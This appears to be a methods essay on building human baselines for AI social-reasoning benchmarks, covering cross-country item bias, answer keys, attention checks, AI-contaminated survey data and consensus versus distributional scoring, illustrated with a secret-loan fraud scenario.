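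Conversely, two countries may have very different totals on an item only because one has more skilled participants, in which case the gap disappears when researchers match people by score. This matching works only if the other items are fair. If half of them also depend on secrecy within the family, people in Country B will score too low, and researchers will match them with less skilled people in Country A.

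The statistics show which items behave differently between countries but not why, so someone who knows both countries has to read those items. The team can correct a bad translation, but a real difference in family life is harder to handle. Leaving the item out makes the countries easier to compare, but removing every such item would leave only situations that people everywhere see alike. A model could then do very well without knowing how families differ, which it would need to know to advise people in both countries. A reasonable compromise is to leave these items out of comparisons between countries and report them separately for each one.

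### Should the answer key differ by country?

When the correct answer follows from the story, it should be the same in every country. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, the correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, whatever the language. If many people in one country answer differently, the translation is the first thing to check.

For manners and other norms, a single answer key can contradict the local preference in most countries. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, people judged an angry remark the most appropriate of the four responses in 26 countries, and doing nothing the most appropriate in the other 31. Using either response as the key would contradict the local preference in at least 26 countries. These differences don't seem to be just an accident of sampling, because students and non-students in the same country mostly agreed, as did people in different cities.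 However, the researchers tested mainly in cities with universities, so they can't say much about the countryside.

In nearly every country, the less appropriate people found a behaviour, the more appropriate they found it to rebuke the person responsible or gossip about them. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.77 for rebukes and −0.67 for gossip. Benchmark designers could therefore use the same rule in every country for items about which of two offences deserves the stronger rebuke, but they would still need local ratings of how bad the offences are.

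Manipulation is a matter of fact, so it might seem to need only one key. But the same clue can be stronger evidence in one country than in another. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 requests for a loan from an online friend come from fraudsters, and that 160 of these fraudsters ask for secrecy. In Country A, only 80 of the 800 sincere friends ask for it, so 160 of the 240 secret requests are fraudulent, or 67 per cent. In Country B, 320 sincere friends do, and the share falls to 160 of 480, or 33 per cent. "Manipulation" would then be the best answer in Country A but not in Country B, even though the fraudsters behave in exactly the same way. (An adviser in Country B should still warn the man, since one chance in three of losing his savings is high.)

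This argument justifies a local key only if secrecy really is more common among sincere friends in Country B, and a local majority vote can't establish that.

Local keys are most troubling when a local norm tolerates harm. Eriksson and colleagues also asked how justified it is for a man to beat his wife, and average answers to questions like this differ between countries. If a benchmark used each country's majority view as its key, a model could earn credit for excusing violence. For items about abuse, exploitation or danger to life, it makes more sense to use one key for all countries, based on the harm itself, and to use local answers only to test whether the model knows what people there are likely to think. Each item should make clear whether the task is to judge the act or to predict local opinion.

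### In which language, and with which country named?

People who take a test in Mexico know which country they are in, but the same Spanish text doesn't indicate to a model whether the scenario is set in Mexico, Spain or Argentina. Researchers can give the model the item in the local language, with or without naming the country, or name the country in an English prompt.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares these options for ten models. The researchers gave them 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers. Naming a culture brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than switching to its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. With every prompt,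 the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The Hofstede results should be read with caution because his scales had poor reliability in the 57-country study.

Naming a country in the prompt reduces a model's bias for most countries, but not all. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which it did so for about 71 to 81 per cent of them. Translation alone can also make a model's answers vary in ways that don't match the real differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found this in the moral judgements of one multilingual model, whose answers were closest to those of people in WEIRD countries.

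*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to test how well models estimate the moral values of people in different countries. The survey covers six values, including care, loyalty and purity, and people rate statements about them from 1 to 5. The researchers asked models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and repeated each question ten times (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

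The researchers then checked whether the use of English explained the result. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. Response styles may explain part of the gap. If people in a country tend to give high ratings, a model that doesn't adjust for this would underestimate their answers even if it represented their values accurately.

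The study used old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2022 to 2024, and versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro), so newer ones might do better. The people in the study said what they believed, while the models predicted what other people would say, so the study didn't measure the models' own judgement. A human baseline for the models' task would come from asking people to predict the average answer in their own country and in others, and people may be bad at that too.

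Researchers should give the model exactly the text that people in each country read, once without naming the country and once naming it. The first version shows what a user who only types the question would get. The second is closer to the participants' situation, since they knew where they were. If the bank's model answers the secret-loan scenario differently when the prompt names Spain than when it names Mexico, the bank can compare each answer with the answers people gave in that country and decide whether to state the customer's country in the app's instructions.

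## How can one tell that the answers are careful and human?

A sample can match the census in every country and still give a poor baseline if some participants click without reading or let a chatbot answer for them. Careless answers usually lower the human score towards chance, while AI-written answers move it towards the models' score.

### What guessing does to the average

Let q be the share of participants who guess, a the accuracy of attentive people and c the score that guessing gives. Then

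observed = (1 − q) × a + q × c

Suppose attentive participants get 85 per cent of four-option items right, but 15 per cent of all participants guess at random. The human baseline is then 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.76. A model that scores 80 per cent would be four points above this baseline, although it is five points below the attentive participants.

In a 2024 study that tested 1,907 people, GPT-4 outscored the human participants on irony, hints and stories about lying. Critics questioned whether the participants had answered carefully. One critic, Natalie Shapira, told IEEE Spectrum that paid participants are known not to always do their best on such tasks.

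Researchers who know q can calculate attentive people's accuracy as a = (observed − q × c) ÷ (1 − q). To estimate q, they can add some four-option questions so easy that anyone who reads them will get them right. Guessers will still get a quarter of these right, so if 11.25 per cent of the answers are wrong, q is 0.1125 ÷ 0.75 = 0.15. The corrected score depends heavily on this estimate. If the observed score is 0.76, attentive people's accuracy is 0.79 when q is 0.05 and 0.93 when q is 0.25. Researchers therefore need to report a range for the corrected baseline, along with the uncorrected score.

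The formula also assumes that each person either reads everything or guesses evenly throughout. But people often start carefully and then tire. Others may click the same option every time, and someone who always clicks C would get the secret loan item right. On items without a key, guessing makes it look as if people hold opinions that nobody holds. If no attentive person thinks the loan request shows sincere friendship, but 15 per cent of participants guess, that option would still get nearly 4 per cent of the answers.

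### What the usual checks miss

An attention check is a plain instruction placed among the questions. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* used "Select 2 here to show that you are paying attention" with students at Berkeley. Such checks catch people who don't read at all, but someone guessing passes a four-option check one time in four. Experienced participants can also learn to spot the checks and skim everything else. The share of people who fail varies widely, and *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* cites 1.3 to 39.5 per cent as the normal range for exclusions.

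A comprehension check tests whether participants know a fact from the scenario, such as who the man is supposed to hide the loan from. Someone who answers correctly has understood the story but may not have thought about the friend's motives.

Time limits are another common filter. *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)* removed people who took less than 40 per cent or more than 250 per cent of the median time, which would be under four minutes or over 25 if the median were ten. This rule misses anyone who takes a break and then clicks at random, and it can remove fast readers. Times for single items are more useful because nobody can read a 100-word scenario in two seconds.

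Researchers can also ask participants whether their data should be used. In the Berkeley study, researchers first told students that their course credit was guaranteed, then asked whether they had paid enough attention for their data to be used. They removed 45 of 229 students because of their answers to this question and another about recent cannabis use. Members of paid panels may be less frank. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, 69 of 509 panel members failed to copy a highlighted word correctly, but none said that their data should be excluded.

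A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to think harder, but it can't help those who are already doing their best, and it suits only items whose answer follows from the story. If the key is the majority's opinion and most people answer "manipulation", a participant who thinks the online friend is in real trouble earns more by giving that answer too. The bonus then rewards predicting what other participants will say instead of judging the friend. A bonus also makes asking a chatbot more tempting.

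### How strict exclusion raises the baseline

Removing everyone who fails a check can cause the opposite error. Suppose that 1,000 people all do their best. The scenarios are easy for 800 of them, who score 90 per cent. The other 200 find them hard and score 65 per cent, so the average is 85. If 5 per cent of the first group and half of the second then fail a demanding comprehension check, the remaining 760 and 100 people average 87 per cent. A model that scores 86 is now below the human baseline, although it scored higher than the average of all 1,000 people.

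*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who repeatedly failed attention checks with 919 who met every criterion. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and conscientiousness. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because a person who clicks at random on a list of symptoms will report more of them than most healthy people. But if the difference is even partly real, excluding people who fail attention checks makes a sample calmer and more conscientious than the population it is meant to represent.

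As with weights, researchers should therefore settle their exclusion rules, and ideally publish them, before they collect any data. Fixing a rule early doesn't make it neutral, though. In one study reported in *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*, preregistered rules cut 301 participants to 219. Of the 82 people removed, 46 were excluded because their acceptance rate in the task itself was above 90 per cent, not because they failed a check. An experimenter may have good reasons for such a rule, but in a human baseline it would remove a type of person. Exclusion rules for a baseline should not depend on how people answered the benchmark's items, except for patterns such as the same letter fifty times in a row.

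The results should appear once for all participants and once for only those who passed the checks, along with the number of people each rule removed. Readers need both averages because, if the model's score lies between them, whether it beats people depends on the exclusion rule.

### Checks in several languages

A check is unfair when careful people fail it more often in one language than in another. Researchers replicating Gervais and Norenzayan's study removed 11 people who were not native English speakers, to keep the sample similar to the original American one. The same rule would remove nearly everyone from an English-language baseline for India.

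Some checks don't work in every language. Participants in the *Signature Emotions* study had to type the highlighted word "fiSH" with the same capitals, but Arabic and Chinese have no capital letters. Time limits need a separate median for each language version. People who read the test in their second language may also paste it into a translation tool, which can look like cheating. The Association for Psychological Science quotes a researcher, Litman, who found that apparent bots in online studies were often people in other countries who spoke little English. They didn't belong in those studies, but researchers may want people like them in a multi-country baseline.

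The pretest of the translation is a good time to find out whether careful readers pass the checks. If a researcher watches twenty people read carefully and four of them still fail a check, the check needs rewriting. Researchers should also report the exclusion rate and the number of dropouts for each country.

### How much of the data does AI write?

The first well-known measurement of AI use by crowd workers is now old. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. A classifier judged 21 of the 46 summaries to be AI-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, which gives the much-quoted range of 33 to 46 per cent. Because there were so few summaries, the 95 per cent intervals run from 20 to 61 per cent. The task was also tedious for people and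 easy for ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about AI use on multiple-choice items. In later work by Veselovsky and colleagues, up to 24 per cent of workers still used AI after being asked not to, according to Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, *PNAS*, 2025) describes an automated respondent that completes whole surveys. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks and could also read a short scenario and answer comprehension questions about it. Passing such checks is therefore no longer evidence that a person answered.

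Westwood's experiment shows that a program can pass a survey, but not how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that such a program would still have to build up a credible account on a recruitment platform and avoid suspicion over many studies. *PNAS* rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is fair.

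Three studies published in 2026 tried to measure AI use in surveys, and each counted something different. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for people who had apparently used AI for at least one written answer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for programs that complete surveys by themselves, among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same five tests for detecting AI to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people tested in person.

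| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Apparent AI help with written answers | 8% of 50 | 84% of 49 |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Programs completing the survey | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on at least one of five AI tests | 6% of 200 | 41% of 100 |

Mechanical Turk did far worse in all three, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The other five platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested had failure rates between 9 and 20 per cent. Prolific's failure rate of 6 per cent did not differ significantly from the 2.4 per cent among people tested in person.

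*AI Agent Prevalence* concludes that careless humans are a much bigger problem than programs. It found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI. This is plausible, but Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't given external researchers access to the detector.

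Platforms have responded with more checks. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists identity verification, more than 50 pre-screening checks and, since February 2026, a check for bots that runs throughout a study. Prolific also promises researchers double their money back for participants flagged by the bot check. Verifying someone's identity shows that a real person owns the account, but that person can still give the questions to a chatbot. Asking people not to do so is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin found no apparent AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked, compared with four cases among 50 they had not asked, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

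### Two kinds of detection error

Tests for detecting AI can flag a person or miss an AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the five tests together flagged 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person. They caught every survey that commercial AI agents completed with simple instructions, but only two-thirds of those that one agent completed with human help. An agent that an expert designed with full knowledge of the tests went undetected every time, but it cost 6.23 dollars per survey, more than the one dollar that participants earned.

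Retraction Watch reports that Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. That is encouraging, but with only 124 human surveys, the true false-positive rate could still be 2 or 3 per cent.

Wrongly flagging 2.4 per cent of people matters a great deal where AI answers are rare. If the five tests caught every AI answer, a failure rate of 6 per cent on Prolific would mean that (6 − 2.4) ÷ (100 − 2.4), or about 3.7 per cent, of respondents were AI. Roughly five of the 12 respondents flagged there would be human. On Mechanical Turk, the same calculation gives only one or two humans among the 41 flagged. A flag is therefore a reason to leave an answer out of one version of the results but a poor reason to refuse payment, and Xu and Malkin paid everyone.

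Researchers can also raise false alarms about their own data. One group suspected bots in one of its Prolific datasets, but accepts in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its evidence, mostly patterns in response times, was insufficient.

The older checks are often wrong when used to detect AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, excluding participants who failed a comprehension check would have left 67 per cent of suspected AI users in the sample and removed 9 per cent of the others. Suspected AI users were not faster either. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference was not statistically significant.

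### Why AI answers hide real differences

If a share p of the "human" answers comes from the model under test, the observed baseline is (1 − p) × people's score + p × the model's score, and the gap between the model and the baseline is 1 − p times the real gap. For example, if people score 85 per cent, the model scores 95 and p is 0.2, the baseline rises to 87 and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. If the model were worse than people, its answers would lower the baseline and shrink the gap in the same proportion. Answers from another company's model would have a similar effect to the extent that the two models answer alike.

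The damage is worse on items where models are scored against the spread of people's answers. Suppose 70 per cent of people say the secret loan shows manipulation and 30 per cent say one cannot tell, while a chatbot says manipulation 98 times in 100. If the chatbot supplies 30 per cent of the answers, the share of "cannot tell" answers falls to about 22 per cent. A model that ignores this minority will then look more human-like than it is. Rilla and colleagues expect AI answers to vary less than people's and to lean towards the norms of WEIRD societies, so contamination could also make countries look more alike.

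There is some evidence that this happens. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers were more alike than the rest, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54 against 0.35. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

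Participants' use of AI makes a human baseline more like the models' results only where AI answered the items themselves. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and answered the multiple-choice ones at random, which would explain their poor comprehension scores. Such people lower a multiple-choice baseline, as other guessers do.

Repeating an older experiment gives a rough check on a whole sample. In *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 521 people on Prolific redid 15 published experiments on everyday reasoning. Their average answers accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the original participants' averages, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 62 per cent. If chatbots had written most of the new answers, the two figures would probably have been closer. This check could easily miss a few dozen AI answers, though, and it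 depends on the quality of the original data.

The most direct safeguard is to test a smaller group under supervision in each country, on the same items. The two groups won't match exactly, because supervised people may try harder and those willing to come to a laboratory may differ from the rest. But if the online participants' answers are closer to the models' than the supervised participants' answers are, on item after item, researchers should suspect that online participants used AI before concluding that the models think like people.

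## How are answers scored when there is no agreed right answer?

Suppose 1,000 people read the secret-loan item carefully and answered it themselves. Of these, 100 chose A (sincere friendship), 150 chose B (carelessness), 600 chose C (manipulation) and 150 chose D (cannot tell). A test-writer could ignore these answers and use her own key, or ask a panel of experts. She could also give a model credit for agreeing with the crowd, or check whether its answers are spread over the options as people's are. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

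### The test-writer's own key

Researchers who score answers against a key written by one person assume that she knows the answer and that the text gives readers enough information to find it. The first assumption may be true without the second. If the test-writer imagined the friend as a fraudster, "manipulation" is correct because she decided so, but four in ten readers didn't infer it from the story.

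The item writer's answer key is enough when the story settles the answer, as it does when a false-belief test asks where Sally will look for her marble. A key also works for role-play tests of deception, because whoever secretly told a character to lie knows who is lying. When an item asks about blame, tone or kindness, the writer's key is only one person's opinion.

Ying and colleagues checked nine benchmarks to measure how often other readers share such opinions. Participants gave 2,685 answers. Instead of picking an option, they moved a slider between 0 and 100, for example from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic", and then used a second slider to show how confident they were. If an item had several separate options, each had its own slider.

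The researchers turned these ratings back into choices to compare them with the published answer keys. For questions with two options, the choice depended on which side of 50 the rating fell. For questions with several sliders, they took the highest-rated option. For supportive language, they divided one scale into thirds: unsupportive, neutral and supportive.

| What the items ask | Agreement with the published key |
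|---|---|
| Which option is more ethical | 88% |
| What a character believes or will do | 82% |
| Whether a remark is ironic | 73% |
| Whether a text is a dark joke | 73% |
| What follows in a fantasy world | 73% |
| Whether an action is morally permissible | 72% |
| What happens in everyday social situations | 68% |
| How to read an ambiguous social story | 53% |
| Whether a remark is supportive | 45% |

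The nine figures average 69.7 per cent. For supportive remarks, participants agreed with the key 45 per cent of the time. This is somewhat above chance, because guessing among three possible answers would give about 33 per cent, but it is still poor for a key that is supposed to be correct. The paper puts chance at 50 per cent and so describes the 45 per cent as below chance.

People sometimes disagree with a correct key. Questions about what a character believes often have an answer that follows from the story, so some of the 18 per cent who disagreed with the key on those questions probably made mistakes. The samples were also small, with 120 answers across the 30 ambiguous stories, or four per story. That is enough to cast doubt on the keys as a set, but too few to write a new key for each story.

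#### What the sliders add

A forced choice hides how close the options were. In one item, Jan comes over one night and searches the house because she is scared a robber might be there, and the question is why she did it. The answer marked correct is "was afraid of criminals", but most participants rated "be safe" and "secure" as very likely too. A model that picked "be safe" would get no credit for an answer most people find reasonable.

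The confidence slider helps interpret middling ratings, because someone who rates a remark 60 for supportiveness may be sure that it is mildly supportive or may have no idea. Ying and colleagues found that people were often confident in their middling ratings. On some items, participants gathered at both ends of the scale and were confident there too, so an average rating near 50 would describe almost none of them. One such item was the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one", which some read as ironic and others took literally.

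### A panel of experts

Using an expert key means assuming that the experts notice something other people miss. This assumption is most believable when the experts find out how their cases ended, as fraud investigators often do. Experts who never get such feedback may agree only because they had the same training.

The same answer can score low against expert opinion and high against popular opinion. Suppose nine of ten investigators choose D for the secret loan, because they have seen many honest people ask for secrecy out of embarrassment, and the tenth chooses C. If a model's score is the share of experts who agree with it, a model that always answers C scores 0.10. Scored against the 1,000 ordinary readers instead, it gets 0.60.

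Situational judgement tests ask how best to behave in a described situation. Their answer keys usually come from experts, so a high score means agreeing with the experts. Models have done well against expert keys for some time. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), three of the five chatbots tested, including Claude and Copilot, did significantly better than the 276 people who took the same test. Newer models tested in 2026 on *NICE*, which also has an expert key, scored slightly higher than people.

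A model can score well on average even if its answers change from run to run. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, Google's Gemini sometimes rated an action as the best choice in one run and the worst in another. A person relying on its advice would see only one of those answers, so researchers should report how often repeated answers contradict each other.

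### What most people chose

Consensus scoring assumes that the more people choose an answer, the better it is. A model that always answers C on the secret-loan item earns 0.60, because 60 per cent of people chose C. People themselves earn less on average. A randomly chosen person has a 10 per cent chance of choosing A and earning 0.10, a 15 per cent chance of choosing B and earning 0.15, and so on:

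0.10² + 0.15² + 0.60² + 0.15² = 0.415

The model therefore scores 18.5 points above the average person, but it may understand the man's situation no better than the 600 people who also chose C. It may have learned only that stories about loans and secrecy usually end in fraud.

This advantage becomes very large over a whole test. For example, a test might have 20 items, on each of which 60 per cent of people choose the most popular answer. If people's choices on different items were independent, the chance of someone choosing the popular answer every time would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A model that always chose it would outscore almost everyone, even though each of its answers was one that most people also gave. Real choices aren't independent, because some people choose the popular answer more often than others, but few people choose it every time.

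Nobody can earn more than 0.60 on this item, so benchmark designers who use consensus scoring should publish the highest possible score. They should also exclude each participant's own answer from the consensus used to score that participant. With only ten participants, including it would add 0.10 to everyone's score.

#### When the majority is wrong

Scoring an answer by the share of people who chose it is reasonable for questions about manners, as long as those people come from the place in question. But for questions about manipulation, as for lie detection, it can give the highest score to people's most common mistake. Suppose a more skilful fraudster wrote the request, so that 60 per cent of readers called it sincere friendship and only 25 per cent called it manipulation. A model that wrongly called it sincere friendship would then score 0.60, and one that correctly called it manipulation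 would score 0.25.

Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* reports that the average annotator failed to notice the moral issue in more than half of the texts that had one. The AI models missed fewer and ranked, on average, in the top quarter of annotators. The researchers scored both people and models against a probabilistic benchmark based on human annotation, so whether a text had a moral issue is itself an estimate. If that estimate gives too much weight to the annotators who most readily see moral issues, it will exaggerate how much the others missed.

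The researchers consider a missed moral issue more dangerous than a false alarm, but consensus scoring doesn't account for that difference. On the secret loan item, a model scores 0.10 for telling the man that his friend is sincere (answer A) and only 0.15 for leaving the matter open (answer D). A safety benchmark therefore needs to count harmful answers separately, whichever answer key it uses. If researchers can't find out how similar requests ended, and a substantial minority of respondents see manipulation, they have good reason to show the item to fraud investigators.

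### The whole distribution of answers

Distributional scoring assumes that people's disagreement is part of the right answer. It compares the shares of people who chose each option with the model's shares. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares. For a model that always answers C, it is

½ × (|0 − 0.10| + |0 − 0.15| + |1 − 0.60| + |0 − 0.15|) = 0.40

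A distance of 0 between the model's answers and people's is a perfect match, and 1 means that the model and people never chose the same option. A distance of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the model's answers would have to move to other options to match people's.

Another common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with the average of the two. Here the average is 0.05 for A, 0.075 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.075 for D. Each distribution's divergence from the average is the sum of share × log₂(share / average share) across the options. Options with a share of zero add nothing.

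- For the model: 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.80) = 0.322
- For people: 0.10 × log₂(2) + 0.15 × log₂(2) + 0.60 × log₂(0.75) + 0.15 × log₂(2) = 0.151

The divergence is the average of these two numbers, about 0.24 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers instead report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.49 here. Anyone comparing results between papers has to check which measure each paper used.

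Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. If everyone rates a remark 4 out of 5, a model that rates it 5 and one that rates it 1 both have a total variation distance of 1. For rating scales, researchers therefore often use the earth mover's distance, which also counts how far the answers have to move. That distance is one step for the first model and three for the second.

These are the results for the secret loan under three of the standards, with C as the test-writer's key:

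| How the test-taker answers | Test-writer's key | Consensus score | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| In the same proportions as people | 60% | 0.415 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among the four options | 25% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Always D | 0% | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The guesser's answers are closer to people's than those of the model that always answers C, although the guesser uses nothing from the story. A small distance on one item is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Researchers need items on which people's answers differ, and they should report the guesser's distance alongside the model's.

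Even two groups of people won't answer in exactly the same proportions. If 40 people answered the item and researchers split them at random into two groups of 20, the total variation distance between the groups would be about 0.19 on average. With 200 people in each group, it would still be about 0.06. A baseline with a few dozen people can show that a model is far from the human distribution, but it can't distinguish a good match from an excellent one.

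#### Disagreement and confusion

People may also disagree because they understood the question differently, and reproducing that disagreement doesn't make a model better. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, cite an earlier study that found models' moral judgements sensitive to wording. Its reworded scenarios included "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". The researchers had participants rate how confusing each scenario was as well as how moral the action was. Models matched people better on scenarios that people found clear, and could predict to some extent which ones people would find confusing. Benchmark-makers could use models to look for unclear items before paying participants, but they would still have to check the items with people.

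#### Answering like people or knowing how people answer

Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a model by asking it the same question many times and counting its answers, or by asking it once what share of people would choose each option. The two methods can give very different results.

When Wu and colleagues ran the same trials ten times, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 varied 72 per cent as much as people's, those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 per cent and those of Claude Opus about 10 per cent. Gemini came much closer to people's answers when it estimated their distribution than when it answered repeatedly. On text experiments, its median distance from people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 with the first method and 0.29 with the second. Guessing evenly across the possible answers gave an average distance of 0.28, so Gemini's repeated answers were about as far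 from people's as guesses were, as in the loan example.

Dillion and colleagues report a similar result for 144 moral scenarios, which 727 Americans rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and for questions about family values asked in 32 countries. Models recovered the range of human opinion better when asked to estimate proportions or the standard deviation than when asked to answer repeatedly. The models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree, but predicted their own errors poorly.

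For most safety purposes, the model's estimate of how people answer is what matters. A model in the bank's app that answered exactly as people do would tell one man in ten that his friend was sincere, and some customers would lose their savings. But a model that correctly estimates that 10 per cent of people see sincere friendship and 15 per cent see carelessness can predict how the man might read the request and explain why it is suspicious. Distributional scoring is also useful for offensive remarks, where a moderator needs to know that a third of readers would be hurt even if most would not.

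### Why models predict norms better than individuals do

The way consensus scores are calculated helps explain one of the best-known results in this field. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling and colleagues paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. In 2025, the researchers asked four models to estimate each scenario's average rating, then calculated how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the averages.

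| Model | Average error, whole numbers | Participants outperformed, whole numbers | Participants outperformed, with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The paper's abstract mixes the two columns of percentages. Its claim that GPT-4.5 outperformed every participant is true only with decimals, but its figures for the other three models are the whole-number results. The whole-number results are fairer because participants could answer only in whole numbers. In those results, GPT-4.5 outperformed 553 of the 555 participants.

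Scoring answers against the average human rating tends to put individual people at a disadvantage, although Häggström, in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), describes the game as "rigged in favor of humans" because human ratings define the right answers. Suppose five people rate a behaviour 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6, and their ratings are off by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points, or 1.6 on average. A model that estimates 6.7 is off by only 0.7, so it outperforms four of the five people. The person who answered 9 may know that others are stricter, but was asked for their own rating, not an estimate of the average.

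The real ratings had about this much spread. The standard error of a scenario's average was typically 0.32, and the paper reports about 40 ratings per scenario, so individual ratings must have had a standard deviation of roughly two points. If they were roughly normally distributed, a typical person would be about 1.6 points from the average even when answering honestly. Participants had a small advantage because their own ratings counted towards the averages, but with 40 raters this brings each person only about 2.5 per cent closer to the target, far too little to make up the difference.

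Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that people and models did different tasks. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness report a shared norm rather than a personal taste, so each rating is an estimate of what society thinks. This argument is plausible for fighting in church but less so for chewing gum on a date. They suggest giving people the models' task.

A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, asked 320 people to estimate the average ratings for the same scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation. Many people gave extreme ratings even when predicting an average, though few scenarios would have had an extreme average.

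People did much better as a group because they made different errors, many of which cancelled out when their estimates were averaged. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar errors. Combining people with models worked best. A fair test should therefore also compare a model with the pooled answer of a group. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, models also outperformed the vast majority of individuals, so the researchers compared the median predictions of laypeople, academic experts and models as well.

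The models' shared errors matter for safety because a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. In the original study, the correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models failed to account for mumbling being a considerate way to talk during a film. Some of the correlation, though probably not much, arises because the researchers compared all four models with the same slightly imprecise human averages.

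Which model scores best can depend on the measure. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 had the larger average error. The share of variation explained, written R², reflects how well a model captures the differences between scenarios. If a model rated everything two points too high, its R² would still be 1. That error doesn't matter when the model is judging which of two remarks is ruder, but it matters a great deal when the model has to decide whether a remark is rude enough to remove.

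As Häggström points out, none of these figures show whether a model follows the norms it knows.

### CogGym: 258 experiments and 50 models

The largest comparison of this kind is CogGym, the source of the 15 repeated experiments in the previous section. Wu and colleagues gathered 258 experiments from 100 published papers, with help from more than 30 laboratories. The experiments cover theory of mind, moral judgement and language interpretation, as well as physical and causal reasoning. Text is used in 91 of them, images in 82 and video in 85.

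To give people and models the same material, the researchers use one standard description of each experiment's instructions, scenarios and response options to produce both the web page that participants see and the prompt that a model receives. An AI system drafts the description, and a researcher compares it with the original experiment and sends back corrections until the two match. The team also asked the original experimenters to check it. The researchers add to the prompt that the model is a participant in a cognitive science experiment.

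Each of the 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, answered every trial ten times, and the researchers compared its average answers with people's. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the share of runs in which the model chose each option with the share of people who chose it. They calculated R² for each experiment and averaged the results.

#### How well could a model possibly do?

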